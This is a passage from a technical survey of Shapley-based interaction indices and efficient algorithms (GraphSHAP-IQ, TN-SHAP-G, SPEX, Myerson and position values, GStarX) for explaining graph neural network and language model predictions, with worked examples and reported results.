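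With k-SII, each pair's score stays at 1/2. Each edge's score is its Shapley value of 1/3 minus half the sum of the scores of the two pairs it belongs to, which gives 1/3 − 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6.

In Faith-Shap, all the edges share one score s by symmetry, and all the pairs share one score p. The fit must be exact with all edges present, so 3s + 3p = 1, or p = 1/3 − s. The true output is 0 for one edge and 0 for two, while the scores predict s and 2s + p = s + 1/3. With three edges, the regression weights all of these coalitions equally, so it minimizes s² + (s + 1/3)². The minimum is at s = −1/6, which makes p = 1/2.

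| Index at order 2 | Each edge | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| k-SII | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The negative scores are corrections that stop the pair scores from adding up to too much, even though no edge ever lowers the output. They also improve the fit. Faith-Shap predicts −1/6 for one edge and 1/6 for two, with a total squared error of 1/6 over the six coalitions. The Shapley-Taylor scores are exactly right for one edge but predict 1/3 for two, with a total squared error of 1/3.

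k-SII and Faith-Shap agree here only because there are so few edges. If four edges produce an output of 1 only when all are present, k-SII gives each pair 1/3 and each edge −1/4, while Faith-Shap gives 0.3 and −0.2. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/6.

These differences come from the weights. At order 2, every index scores a pair by a weighted average of the same discrete derivatives. With four edges, two others may be present or absent, and the total weights are as follows:

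| Index | Neither other edge present | One present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII and k-SII | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the four-edge example, the derivative is 1 when both other edges are present and 0 otherwise, so the last column gives the pair scores.

### How large should the groups be?

All three efficient indices equal the Shapley value at order 1 and the Möbius interactions at order n. The Möbius interactions reproduce every output exactly but require a score for every subset. A molecule with 31 bonds has 31 scores at order 1, 496 at order 2, 4,991 at order 3 and about 2.1 billion at order 31.

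A low order is easier to read, but it can also mislead. These are the k-SII scores for Example 3 at each order:

| Order | Each edge | Each pair | All three edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | no score | no score |
| 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | no score |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The score of a single edge goes from positive to negative to zero while the model stays the same, so a negative score at order 2 does not show that the edge counts against the prediction.

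Muschalik and colleagues used an algorithm called GraphSHAP-IQ to compute exact interactions in molecules, with atoms rather than bonds as the players. They trained one GNN to recognize benzene rings. In a 21-atom molecule containing a benzene ring, the largest positive Möbius interaction belonged to the ring's six carbon atoms, as one would hope, since any five of them alone would not form a benzene ring.

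An explanation of order 2 cannot show the ring as a unit. Suppose the six-way term were worth 1 and every other term were 0. The Shapley-Taylor index would give 1/15 to each of the 15 pairs of ring atoms. Faith-Shap would give each pair 1/7 and each atom about −0.19, and k-SII would give each pair 1/5 and each atom −1/3. A chemist would have to recognize the ring from 15 equal pair scores, and the negative atom scores from Faith-Shap and k-SII would make every carbon atom look like evidence against benzene.

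Muschalik and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with pyridine, a similar ring with a nitrogen atom in place of one carbon. The GNN correctly classified it as not benzene, and the Shapley values highlighted the nitrogen. But the order-2 Shapley-Taylor scores gave the nitrogen 0 by itself and non-zero interactions with the neighbouring carbons. The pairs among the five carbons counted against benzene, most strongly for carbons on opposite sides of the ring. The researchers suspect that the nitrogen's pair scores reflect interactions among three or more atoms, because the order-2 Shapley-Taylor index assigns all of those to pairs.

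Order 2 worked better for a 30-atom molecule that a GNN had correctly labelled mutagenic. In both the order-2 k-SII scores and the Möbius interactions, the bonds in the nitro groups contributed most, not the nitrogen atom by itself. Shapley values would have hidden this because they credit each atom separately.

However, the result does not show whether two N=O bonds reinforce each other. A "bond" here is an interaction between a nitrogen atom and an oxygen atom, so the closest counterpart to an interaction between the two bonds is the three-way term for the nitrogen and both oxygens. At order 2, k-SII adds half of that term to each of the three pairs of atoms, so only a higher order can separate it from the effect of each bond alone.

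For text, pairwise interactions are often sufficient. Tsai and colleagues explained a language model's prediction that a movie review containing the words "Never forgot" was positive. Each word by itself counted against a positive review, but their interaction was 0.818 in favour. In a water network that Muschalik and colleagues studied, the predicted spread of chlorine depended mostly on single nodes, so even pairs added little.

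Higher-order interactions can also be harder to measure. Many explainers define v as an average over random replacements for the missing features, so estimates of v contain sampling error. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, whose output depends on a single interaction among a known number of features. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but no reasonable number of samples let them do more than detect a seven-way one. Small samples also produced lower-order effects that did not exist. Muschalik and colleagues avoid this sampling error by replacing each masked atom's features with one fixed average.

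### Is the choice of index principled?

Each index has a uniqueness theorem or a clear construction, but the theorems start from different assumptions. SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all satisfy versions of linearity (called additivity above), symmetry and the dummy axiom. Adding efficiency leaves only the Shapley value for single features, but it leaves more than one possible index for pairs. In Example 3, symmetry and efficiency require only that 3s + 3p = 1, where s is the score of a single edge and p is the score of a pair. Any s is possible with a suitable p, so another condition is needed to determine s.

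Grabisch and Roubens add a recursive axiom. For a pair i and j, it requires their interaction to equal the value of i when j is always present minus its value when j is always absent. In Example 3, if y is always present, x and z share an output of 1 equally, so x gets 1/2. If y is always absent, x gets 0. The difference, 1/2, is the SII score. This is a sensible definition of interaction, and it is not a rule for dividing up the output.

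Dhamdhere and colleagues replace the recursive axiom with efficiency and an interaction distribution axiom. The new axiom covers functions like the one in Example 3, where the output depends on one group being complete. It assigns 0 to any group smaller than both that group and k. With symmetry and efficiency, this means each pair in Example 3 must get 1/3.

They argue that without efficiency, SII exaggerates interactions. Their example combines three separate effects of 1 with a three-way interaction worth c. The SII pair scores sum to 3c/2, and k-SII lowers the single scores to correct for this. They give the corrected single scores as 1 − c/3, but their formula yields 1 − c/6, which is also what efficiency requires. A corrected single score is therefore negative only when c exceeds 6, not 3 as they state.

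Their second example is a majority vote among three features. Two votes have an interaction of 1 when the third is missing and −1 when it is present, because either of them then completes a majority. SII weights the two cases equally, so every pair scores 0. They find this unreasonable, since a majority first arises with two votes. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the first case twice the weight and reports 1/3, but a user who saw only that number would miss that the two votes are substitutes when the third is present.

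Tsai and colleagues consider the recursive axiom less natural than the original Shapley axioms, and they argue that the interaction distribution axiom favours the largest groups too strongly. In place of both axioms, they require the scores to be the solution of a weighted regression on v. Together with linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency, this requirement determines the regression weights and leaves Faith-Shap as the only possible index.

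Tsai and colleagues' main example is an invented task for up to 11 people. A person working alone earns nothing. A larger team earns 1 per member, minus 0.1 for every pair of members. Two people who join a team of at least two have an interaction of −0.1, so they expect a pair score near −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, SII gives 0 and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. The Shapley-Taylor score is positive because the index gives the most weight to the case where the two people have no other teammates, and their interaction in that case is 1.9.

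Faith-Shap comes close to the true earnings for teams of every size. A team of two earns 1.9, and the Faith-Shap scores predict about 1.8, while the Shapley-Taylor scores predict 0.1. Faith-Shap is far off only for a person working alone, who earns nothing but gets a score of 0.95. Shapley-Taylor correctly gives that person a score of 0. Which error matters more depends on whether the user cares about people working alone or in teams.

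Other starting points are also reasonable. Grabisch and Roubens also define an index based on the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally and does not satisfy efficiency even for single players. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) applies a gradient-based attribution method twice, so that the second pass divides each feature's score among all the features. If the model multiplies two inputs and the baseline is zero, the pair gets only half of the product, and each input's interaction with itself gets a quarter. All the Shapley-based indices above would assign the whole product to the pair at order 2.

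Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, describe many of these methods as different policies for distributing the same underlying interactions. They conclude that researchers need to identify their goals and contexts before choosing one. This seems right, because the proofs derive scores from the chosen axioms but cannot show which axioms suit a given use. Researchers have not settled on one index. For example, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) derives separate formulas for Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor.

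The Möbius interactions depend less on convention, because only one set of numbers reproduces every output by addition. But they still depend on the value function v. Bordt and von Luxburg show that different value functions correspond to different ways of splitting the same model into parts, so changing how an explainer removes edges can change every interaction.

The Shapley-Taylor index has a practical drawback for GNNs when the explainer deletes edges. It gives the most weight to nearly empty graphs and takes its single-edge scores entirely from graphs with at most one edge, which are the least like the training data. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this with the Myerson-Taylor index, a variant in which only connected nodes can interact.

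If k-SII and Shapley-Taylor differ at order 2 for the same v, the model must contain interactions among three or more edges, and the user should look at a higher order before interpreting the pairs. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are no such interactions, since several of them can cancel out.

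## Can interactions be computed without trying every coalition?

In general, an exact interaction score depends on the model's output for every coalition. A molecule with 30 atoms as the players has 2^30 coalitions, or about 1.07 billion. At 10,000 queries a second, evaluating them all would take about 30 hours. A molecule with 40 atoms would take more than three years.

Quantum computing has not yet removed this obstacle. In *QGShap*, Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025) propose a quantum routine for Shapley values, but their method still runs the GNN on every coalition first. They tested it only on graphs of 8 nodes, and simulating the quantum part took 31 hours for one dataset and 42 for another.

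Other methods avoid most of the queries by assuming that the network's layers limit which atoms can interact, that a compact formula can reproduce v, or that only a few interactions are large.

### Interactions that the layers rule out

GraphSHAP-IQ, the algorithm that Muschalik and colleagues used for the benzene and nitro examples, relies on receptive fields. Masking anything outside a node's receptive field does not change the node's final representation.

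Many Möbius interactions are exactly zero because a node's representation depends only on the nodes in its receptive field. The Möbius interaction of a group S adds and subtracts the outputs for all subsets of S. If S includes a node j outside node i's receptive field, these subsets form pairs that differ only in whether they contain j. Node i has the same representation for both subsets in a pair, and their terms have opposite signs, so they cancel and the interaction for node i is zero.

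If the network sums or averages the nodes' representations and its output layer is linear, then v is a weighted sum of these representations plus a constant. Möbius interactions add across the terms of a sum, so a group can have a non-zero interaction only if at least one node's receptive field contains the entire group.

GraphSHAP-IQ lists every set of atoms that fits inside some receptive field and runs the network once on each. These outputs are enough because the Möbius interaction of a group depends only on the outputs for its subsets, which fit inside the same receptive field. The algorithm then converts the Möbius interactions into Shapley values, k-SII or any other index without running the network again.

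A chain of 30 atoms shows how much this saves. In a one-layer GNN, each receptive field contains an atom and its direct neighbours. The sets that fit are the empty set, 30 single atoms, 57 pairs at most two steps apart and 28 runs of three atoms, which makes 116 queries. More layers widen the receptive fields:

| Layers | Atoms in a full receptive field | Queries for a chain of 30 atoms |
|---|---|---|
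| 1 | 3 | 116 |
| 2 | 5 | 432 |
| 3 | 7 | 1,600 |

Doubling the length of the chain only roughly doubles these numbers. For any graph with n nodes, Muschalik and colleagues prove that

number of queries ≤ Σ 2^|R(i)| ≤ n × 2^r,

where R(i) is the receptive field of node i, the sum runs over all nodes, and r is the size of the largest receptive field. If the GNN has ℓ layers and no node has more than d neighbours, r is at most 1 + d + d² + … + d^ℓ. The cost is still exponential, but in the size of a neighbourhood and not in the size of the graph.

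For the 30-atom mutagenic molecule discussed above, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 queries, about 140,000 times fewer than 2^30. Muschalik and colleagues report these approximate speed-ups for sets of molecules and proteins:

| Dataset | Average nodes | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 20.6 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10² |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 10⁵ | 10⁴ | 10² |
| ENZYMES | 32.6 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10³ |
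| BZR | 35.8 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 10⁵ | 10³ | 10² |
| COX2 | 41.2 | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |

PROTEINS and COX2 have graphs of similar size, but the PROTEINS graphs have many more edges, so their receptive fields grow faster with each layer. Even some graphs with more than 100 nodes needed fewer than 100,000 queries when the model had one or two layers.

Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, ran GraphSHAP-IQ on individual molecules from Mutagenicity and recorded where it becomes impractical:

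| Atoms | Largest receptive field | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 4,096 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 10 | 2,607 | 1.7 |
| 36 | 13 | 17,037 | 12.7 |
| 41 | 16 | 86,319 | 171 |
| 47 | 17 | 286,782 | 928 |

In the 12-atom molecule, one receptive field covers all the atoms, so the method saves no computation. The 16-atom molecule needs less computation despite being larger, because its largest receptive field has only 10 atoms.

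When exact calculation takes too much computation, GraphSHAP-IQ can ignore Möbius interactions above a chosen size. Muschalik and colleagues found that this beat existing estimators when most interactions involved only a few atoms. They also gave existing estimators the list of interactions that must be zero, which substantially improved the accuracy of all of them except one based on random orderings.

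### Why the output layer has to be linear

A non-linear output layer can make two atoms interact even if no receptive field contains both. Suppose two distant atoms each add 1 to the pooled score, and the output layer returns the score minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is 0 with either atom alone and 1 with both, so their interaction is 1.

Converting logits to probabilities is also non-linear and can change interactions, as in the nitro group example. The theorem therefore covers the logits that Muschalik and colleagues explain, but its guarantee does not hold for an explainer that records probabilities, even if the network's output layer is linear.

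Muschalik and colleagues tested this condition by training two versions of a two-layer GNN on Mutagenicity, one with a linear output layer and one with a small neural network instead. The two were about equally accurate. Their Möbius interactions differed substantially, and the non-linear version had some among atoms that shared no receptive field. Their low-order explanations were similar, and both highlighted the nitro groups.

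The linear condition is not very restrictive, since many GNNs meet it and predict about as well as more complicated ones. But the researchers point out that SubgraphX and several later methods implicitly treat interactions beyond the receptive field as negligible. If the output layer is non-linear, this assumption is worth checking before relying on those methods. One way is to compute the interaction between two atoms that are never in the same receptive field, which needs only four queries for each choice of the other atoms.

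GraphSHAP-IQ's experiments all used nodes as players, but the cancellation argument also works for edges. If deleting a distant edge does not change a node's representation, that node adds nothing to the interaction of any group containing the edge. In the chain of 30 atoms, computing the interactions between the 29 edges would take 58 queries for a one-layer GNN. Some GNNs scale each message according to how many neighbours the sender has. In these models, deleting an edge just outside the receptive field changes a message inside it, so the explainer has to include that edge too.

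### Fitting a formula to the outputs

Heidari and Rabusseau's own method, TN-SHAP-G, runs the GNN on a sample of coalitions and fits a compact formula, called a surrogate, to the outputs. It then calculates all the scores from the surrogate without running the GNN again. The method does not need a linear output layer or any knowledge of the network's layers.

The surrogate is a tensor network, which represents a very large table by combining many small ones. Each node of the input graph gets a small table, whose entries depend on whether the node is present and on one index for each of its neighbours. Each pair of neighbouring nodes shares one index, which can take χ values. To predict the output for a coalition, the surrogate multiplies one entry from each small table and adds up these products over all values of the shared indices.

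Example 1 shows what χ controls. Let a, b, c and d each equal 1 when its edge is present and 0 when it is absent. The contribution of a and b is 0.6 × a × b, a single product of a factor for a and a factor for b, so a shared index with one value (χ = 1) would be enough. The contribution of c and d is 0.3 − 0.3 × (1 − c) × (1 − d), which is a sum of two products and needs χ = 2.

The whole of Example 1 also splits into two products when a and b are separated from c and d, because the two contributions add up. In the worst case, however, separating one group of ten players from another would take 1,024 products. Heidari and Rabusseau prove that, for any cut of the graph into two parts, the surrogate can represent at most as many products as the χ values of the cut edges multiplied together. A small surrogate can therefore fit well only if distant parts of the graph depend on each other in simple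 ways. This is the method's main assumption, and it is plausible for GNNs that pass messages between neighbours.

To compute a player's Shapley value from the surrogate, we can assume that each of the other players is present with probability t, then average the player's expected contribution over all t from 0 to 1. In Example 1, edge a adds 0.6 if b is present, so its expected contribution is 0.6t and its Shapley value is 0.3. Edge c adds 0.3 if d is absent, so its expected contribution is 0.3(1 − t) and its Shapley value is 0.15.

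The same calculation works for pairs. In Example 3, x and y have an interaction of 1 if z is present and 0 otherwise, so their average interaction is t. Averaging over t gives their SII score of 1/2. A player's average contribution is always a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, so the surrogate's values at n choices of t determine it exactly. Any error in the scores therefore comes from fitting the surrogate.

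### How accurate are scores from a surrogate?

Heidari and Rabusseau checked TN-SHAP-G against exact scores on molecules of up to 20 atoms. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. For single atoms, TN-SHAP-G took about 50 queries to exceed 0.95. Sampling random orders took 500, and SHAP-IQ, a general estimator of interactions, took 5,000.

The results for pairs of atoms were less consistent. The table below gives results for Mutagenicity. The fit is R² on coalitions left out of the surrogate's training data, where 1 means perfect prediction.

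| How the explainer removes an atom | Largest molecule | Fit (R²) | Similarity, single atoms | Similarity, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average features | 14 atoms | 0.997 | 0.9999 | 0.991 |
| Deletes the atom | 14 atoms | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.886 |
| Average features | 20 atoms | 0.953 | 0.997 | 0.868 |
| Sets all features to one | 20 atoms | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.719 |

In the last row, the surrogate predicted the outputs almost perfectly but got the pairs badly wrong, so R² alone is not enough to judge interaction scores. This can happen because a pair's score combines four outputs, two added and two subtracted, and their errors can add up. If the surrogate's predictions are off by at most ε, a Shapley value can be off by up to 2ε, a pair's SII by up to 4ε, and the SII of a group of k by up to 2^k × ε. When most of the output comes from single atoms, errors that hardly affect R² can be as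 large as the interactions.

Choosing the training coalitions carefully helps. For triangles of three mutually connected atoms, the similarity was 0.48 with a sample designed for single atoms and pairs, and 0.91 with a sample that included more coalitions differing only in the atoms of a triangle. This works because the input graph shows where the triangles are, so an interaction in an unexpected place would not get the extra samples.

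For small molecules, GraphSHAP-IQ is usually the better choice if the output layer is linear. In one comparison on 20 molecules of up to 20 atoms, TN-SHAP-G took 198 seconds to produce a first explanation and GraphSHAP-IQ took 12. A single run of GraphSHAP-IQ returns every Möbius interaction, and a user can save these and convert them to any index later, so there is little reason to run it again. This weakens Heidari and Rabusseau's argument that TN-SHAP-G becomes faster when a user asks for scores on the same molecule repeatedly, since it only has to train once.

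TN-SHAP-G is more useful for large graphs. GraphSHAP-IQ could handle fewer than 30% of the graphs in PROTEINS and ran out of memory on all four large graphs in a direct comparison. For graphs of 100 to 620 nodes, TN-SHAP-G first merges the nodes into 12 to 18 regions, then uses 20 to 40 queries per node. Its R² stayed above 0.8. Nobody can compute exact scores for graphs this large to compare with, and the results on small molecules suggest that an R² of 0.8 is weak evidence that the scores for pairs are accurate.

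The method also relies on the assumption of local dependence. Heidari and Rabusseau tried it on a graph transformer, in which every node can exchange information directly with every other node. After tuning, R² was only 0.52 across six molecules, although the similarity for single atoms was 0.92.

They also describe how to use edges as the players, by keeping the edges in each coalition and deleting the others or setting their weights to zero. They report no experiments with edges. The closest evidence is the test that deleted atoms, which also removes their bonds. That test gave less accurate pair scores than masking features did, which they attribute to the changed message paths. Deleting edges also changes these paths, so interactions between edges may be harder to fit than the main results suggest.

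### Finding a few large interactions

Text has no graph that limits which words can interact. A passage of 100 words contains about 75 million groups of five words. Methods for language models instead assume that nearly all interactions are negligible and try to find the few large ones without checking each group.

*Learning to Understand* (2024) provides theory for this approach. If K Möbius interactions are non-zero and their positions are random, its algorithm can recover all of them with on the order of K × n queries, where n is the number of features. If no interaction involves more than t features, a variant needs on the order of K × t × log n queries under certain assumptions. The variant uses group testing, which finds a few positive samples among many by testing them in pools.

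According to *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), this algorithm works poorly on real models. The Möbius interaction of k features adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so small irregularities in the outputs can accumulate. SPEX therefore looks for Fourier coefficients, which are averages and so keep small irregularities small. The Fourier coefficient of a group T is the average of v(S) over all coalitions S, with v(S) negated whenever S contains an odd number of T's members.

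The part of Example 1 that belongs to a and b has four Fourier coefficients: 0.15 for the empty set, −0.15 for a, −0.15 for b and 0.15 for the pair. Converting these back into a Möbius interaction for the pair multiplies the pair's coefficient by 4, which gives 0.6. For a alone, the conversion adds the coefficients of a and the pair, −0.15 and 0.15, and multiplies the sum by −2, which gives 0.

SPEX chooses its coalitions so that it can calculate sums of many Fourier coefficients from relatively few outputs. If only a few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them. SPEX then repeats the queries with certain features switched between present and absent. Each coefficient corresponds to a group of features, and its sign reverses if that group contains an odd number of the switched features, so the pattern of reversals identifies the group. An error-correcting code determines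 which features to switch, so that SPEX can still identify the group when some signs are wrong.

With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions among up to five of them. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features need about 1.5 times as many. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately. In one example with 128 sentences, and so 341,376 possible groups of three, the top three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

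Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the model has many important interactions. SPEX also fixes all its masks in advance. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) instead studies methods that use the results of earlier queries to choose later ones.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many queries for the same quality of fit. It masks features at random and trains decision trees to predict the model's outputs. It then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees, which requires no further queries, and keeps the largest. In two tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fit. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear model.

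Decision trees work well here because the large coefficients tend to be nested. On average, when a group had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one member. These smaller groups can have large coefficients without having effects of their own. In Example 3, x, y and z do nothing unless all three are present, yet all eight Fourier coefficients have size 1/8. The nesting still helps a tree find the interaction, because each edge makes some difference on average, so the tree can add them one at a time.

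The odd-number function from the first section is the opposite case. Apart from the constant, its only non-zero coefficient belongs to all three inputs together. No single input changes the average output, so splitting a tree on any one of them first does not improve its fit. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that their trees do worse on functions with a few large interactions that are not nested.

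### How few interactions are there?

Two papers from 2026 support the assumption that language models use few interactions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 to 150 interactions per prompt are typically enough to match a model's output closely, whichever of the chosen words are masked. The paper counts both AND interactions, which have an effect when all their words are present, like Möbius interactions, and OR interactions, which have an effect when at least one word is present. Including OR interactions shortens the description of redundant features. For example, fully describing edges c and d in Example 1 takes three non-zero Möbius interactions but only one OR interaction, with a value of 0.3.

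Lou and colleagues compared 15 open models and found that the interactions two models shared on the same prompt tended to involve fewer words than those found in only one. The unshared interactions also largely cancelled each other out. This suggests that a search limited to small groups of words will find much of what the models share, though it could miss interactions specific to one model.

Finding even a short list of interactions can take a lot of computation. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, give the same range of 50 to 150 interactions, but note that extracting them takes exponentially many queries without approximations. They treat only a sample of the words in each prompt as features, so the range covers only interactions among those words. A long prompt with every word as a feature could have more.

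It is not yet known how well these methods would find interactions between the edges of a graph. Large groups could be a particular problem. All six carbon atoms of a benzene ring are present in only 1 of every 64 random coalitions. If the model responds only to the complete ring, the effect is spread over 64 Fourier coefficients, each 1/64 the size of the full effect. The tested version of SPEX is also designed for groups of up to about five features. If the output layer is linear, an explainer for GNNs could make the search easier by considering only groups that fit inside one receptive field.

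## Should parts of the graph that are not connected count as a group?

GraphSHAP-IQ ignores certain interactions because the network's layers make them exactly zero. Some researchers propose a stricter limit on coalitions made of disconnected pieces. A coalition is connected if a path inside it joins any two of its atoms. In a chain of 30 atoms, only 465 of the 1.07 billion coalitions are connected, but a Shapley value also averages over the disconnected ones.

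One objection is that scattered atoms are out of distribution for a GNN trained on whole molecules. Another is that no message can pass between the pieces if the explainer deletes the atoms in between.

*GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a GNN that classifies the sentiment of sentences, with words as nodes and grammatical links as edges. A positive review describes something as "good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". In the graph, "not" connects to "good" only through "bad". The Shapley value of "good" still includes the coalition of just "not" and "good", which makes "good" look less positive.

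### Myerson's restricted game

In 1977, Roger Myerson, in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games*, studied games in which a network determines who can cooperate. His restricted game replaces v with

v_G(S) = Σ v(R), summed over the connected parts R of S.

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of a restricted game in which a connected coalition keeps its original value and a disconnected one gets the sum of the values of its connected parts. The definition assumes that v(∅), the value of the empty coalition, is 0, so an explainer should first subtract the model's output for the empty graph. Otherwise, it would count that baseline once for every connected part.

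Example 4 is a path of three nodes, 1–2–3. The output is 1 if nodes 1 and 3 are both present, and 0 otherwise.

| Coalition | v | Restricted game |
|---|---|---|
| any single node | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} or {2, 3} | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

Node 2 never changes v, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. In the restricted game, nodes 1 and 3 together have a value of 0 unless node 2 connects them. All three nodes are equally necessary, so each has a Myerson value of 1/3. On a longer chain, the Myerson value splits an effect that depends on two distant nodes equally among those two and every node between them. If they are nine steps apart, each of the ten nodes gets a tenth.

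In Example 4, the prediction does not depend on messages that node 2 carries between the other two nodes. If it did, deleting node 2 would make v({1, 3}) equal to 0, and the ordinary Shapley values would be 1/3 each. But the network returns 1 for nodes 1 and 3 alone, and node 2 gets a share only because the restricted game replaces that 1 with 0. In general, the Myerson value differs from the Shapley value only if the network's output for some disconnected coalition differs from the sum of its outputs for the coalition's connected parts.

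Allowing only connected coalitions saves queries, because the explainer doesn't have to run the network on the others. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) describes an exact algorithm that visits each connected coalition once. The saving is huge for a chain of nodes, but a central node with 29 neighbours still has about 537 million connected coalitions.

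Larger graphs therefore need sampling, and the restriction can make sampling harder. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a central node with four neighbours, where a coalition is worth the square of its size. Without the restriction, the centre contributes 25 − 16 = 9 when added last. With it, the four neighbours are worth only 1 each until the centre connects them, so the centre contributes 25 − 4 = 21. Contributions that vary more take more samples to average accurately. The method that worked best in the paper's tests computes the smallest and largest coalitions exactly and samples the rest.

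Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, apply a similar idea to text, where each word connects to the next. When their C-Shapley method scores "not" in "It is not heartwarming", it uses unbroken runs of words such as "not heartwarming" and skips the unnatural fragment "It not heartwarming". They present C-Shapley as a fast approximation to the Shapley value that is accurate when a word is nearly independent of the words outside a run, given the other words in the run. They state that it equals the Myerson value if the effects of separate runs add up and the method considers runs of any length.

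Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in the C-Shapley formula. A connected group of u nodes with ℓ neighbours outside it should have the weight

(u − 1)! ℓ! / (u + ℓ)!.

This is the chance that, in a random order, the rest of the group comes before the node being scored and all the neighbours come after it. The C-Shapley formula uses ℓ = 2 throughout, which is correct only for runs with a word on each side. When the run is the whole of a three-word text, the weight should be 1/3, but the formula gives 1/30.

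### Making the links the players

The position value assigns credit to the links first. R. Meessen introduced it in a 1988 thesis, and *On the position value for communication situations* (Borm, Owen and Tijs, 1992) developed it further. The value of a set of links is what the restricted game gives when all the nodes are present but only those links exist. Each link gets its Shapley value in this new game, and half of that value goes to each of the two nodes it connects.

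In Example 4, connecting nodes 1 and 3 takes both links, so each link alone is worth 0 and the two together are worth 1. Each link has a Shapley value of 1/2, which is split equally between the nodes at its ends. Node 2 is on both links, so it gets 1/2, while nodes 1 and 3 get 1/4 each. Leipzig University's *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* uses the same numbers to point out that the Myerson value does not reward the middle player for connecting the other two.

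The two values also differ in how scores change when a link is removed. Myerson's fairness axiom requires the scores of the link's two ends to change by the same amount. Removing link 1–2 from Example 4 reduces every score to 0, so nodes 1 and 2 each lose a Myerson value of 1/3. Under the position value, node 1 loses 1/4 and node 2 loses 1/2.

Zhang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for explanations to assume that two linked nodes lose equally when the link between them is removed. In the film review, removing the link between "quite" and "good" leaves "quite" as an isolated neutral word, while "good" is still positive and keeps its other links.

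Explanations in terms of edges do not need the last step of the position value, because the links already have their own scores. Links can also have interaction scores. In Example 4, the interaction of the two links is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which correctly shows that each is useless without the other in the restricted game. GNNShap and EdgeSHAPer already treat edges as players, but they use the network's actual output after deleting edges instead of summing over connected parts. Zhang and colleagues suggest edge-based values like this one as future work.

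### How GStarX moves credit between neighbours

GStarX scores nodes by a value that the game theorists Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro proposed. When a node j joins a neighbouring coalition S, their surplus is what they produce together beyond what they produce separately:

p(j, S) = v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) − v({j}).

Every connected coalition then receives a fraction τ of the surplus from each of its neighbours:

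v*(S) = v(S) + τ Σ p(j, S), summed over the neighbours j of S.

The new value v* of a disconnected coalition is the sum of the new values of its connected parts. The calculation repeats with v* in place of v until the values stop changing. Each node's score is its final value as a coalition of one. If τ is small enough, the scores do not depend on it.

Example 4 settles after two rounds with τ = 1/2:

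| Round | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

In round 1, the pair {1, 2} has a surplus of 1 with node 3 and receives half of it. The same happens to {2, 3} with node 1. In round 2, node 1 receives half of the 1/2 that {1, 2} is now worth. Node 2 receives 1/4 through each of its two neighbours. In round 3, every surplus is 0. These scores match the position value, but the two may differ on other graphs.

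Zhang and colleagues compare this procedure to message passing, because nearby nodes exchange credit over many rounds and distant ones exchange little. In GStarX, v(S) is the predicted probability for the nodes in S minus the average probability over the dataset. An exact calculation requires the value of every coalition, so for graphs with more than ten nodes, GStarX samples smaller subgraphs, scores the nodes in each and averages the results. The highest-scoring nodes form the explanation.

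The researchers combined the removal test and the keep test into one number, where higher is better, and reported each method's best result across eight explanation sizes. BACE, BBBP and MUTAG contain molecules, GraphSST2 and Twitter contain sentences, and BA2Motifs contains synthetic graphs.

| Dataset | GraphSVX | SubgraphX | GStarX |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motifs | 0.502 | 0.605 | 0.582 |
| BACE | 0.507 | 0.552 | 0.593 |
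| BBBP | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.523 |
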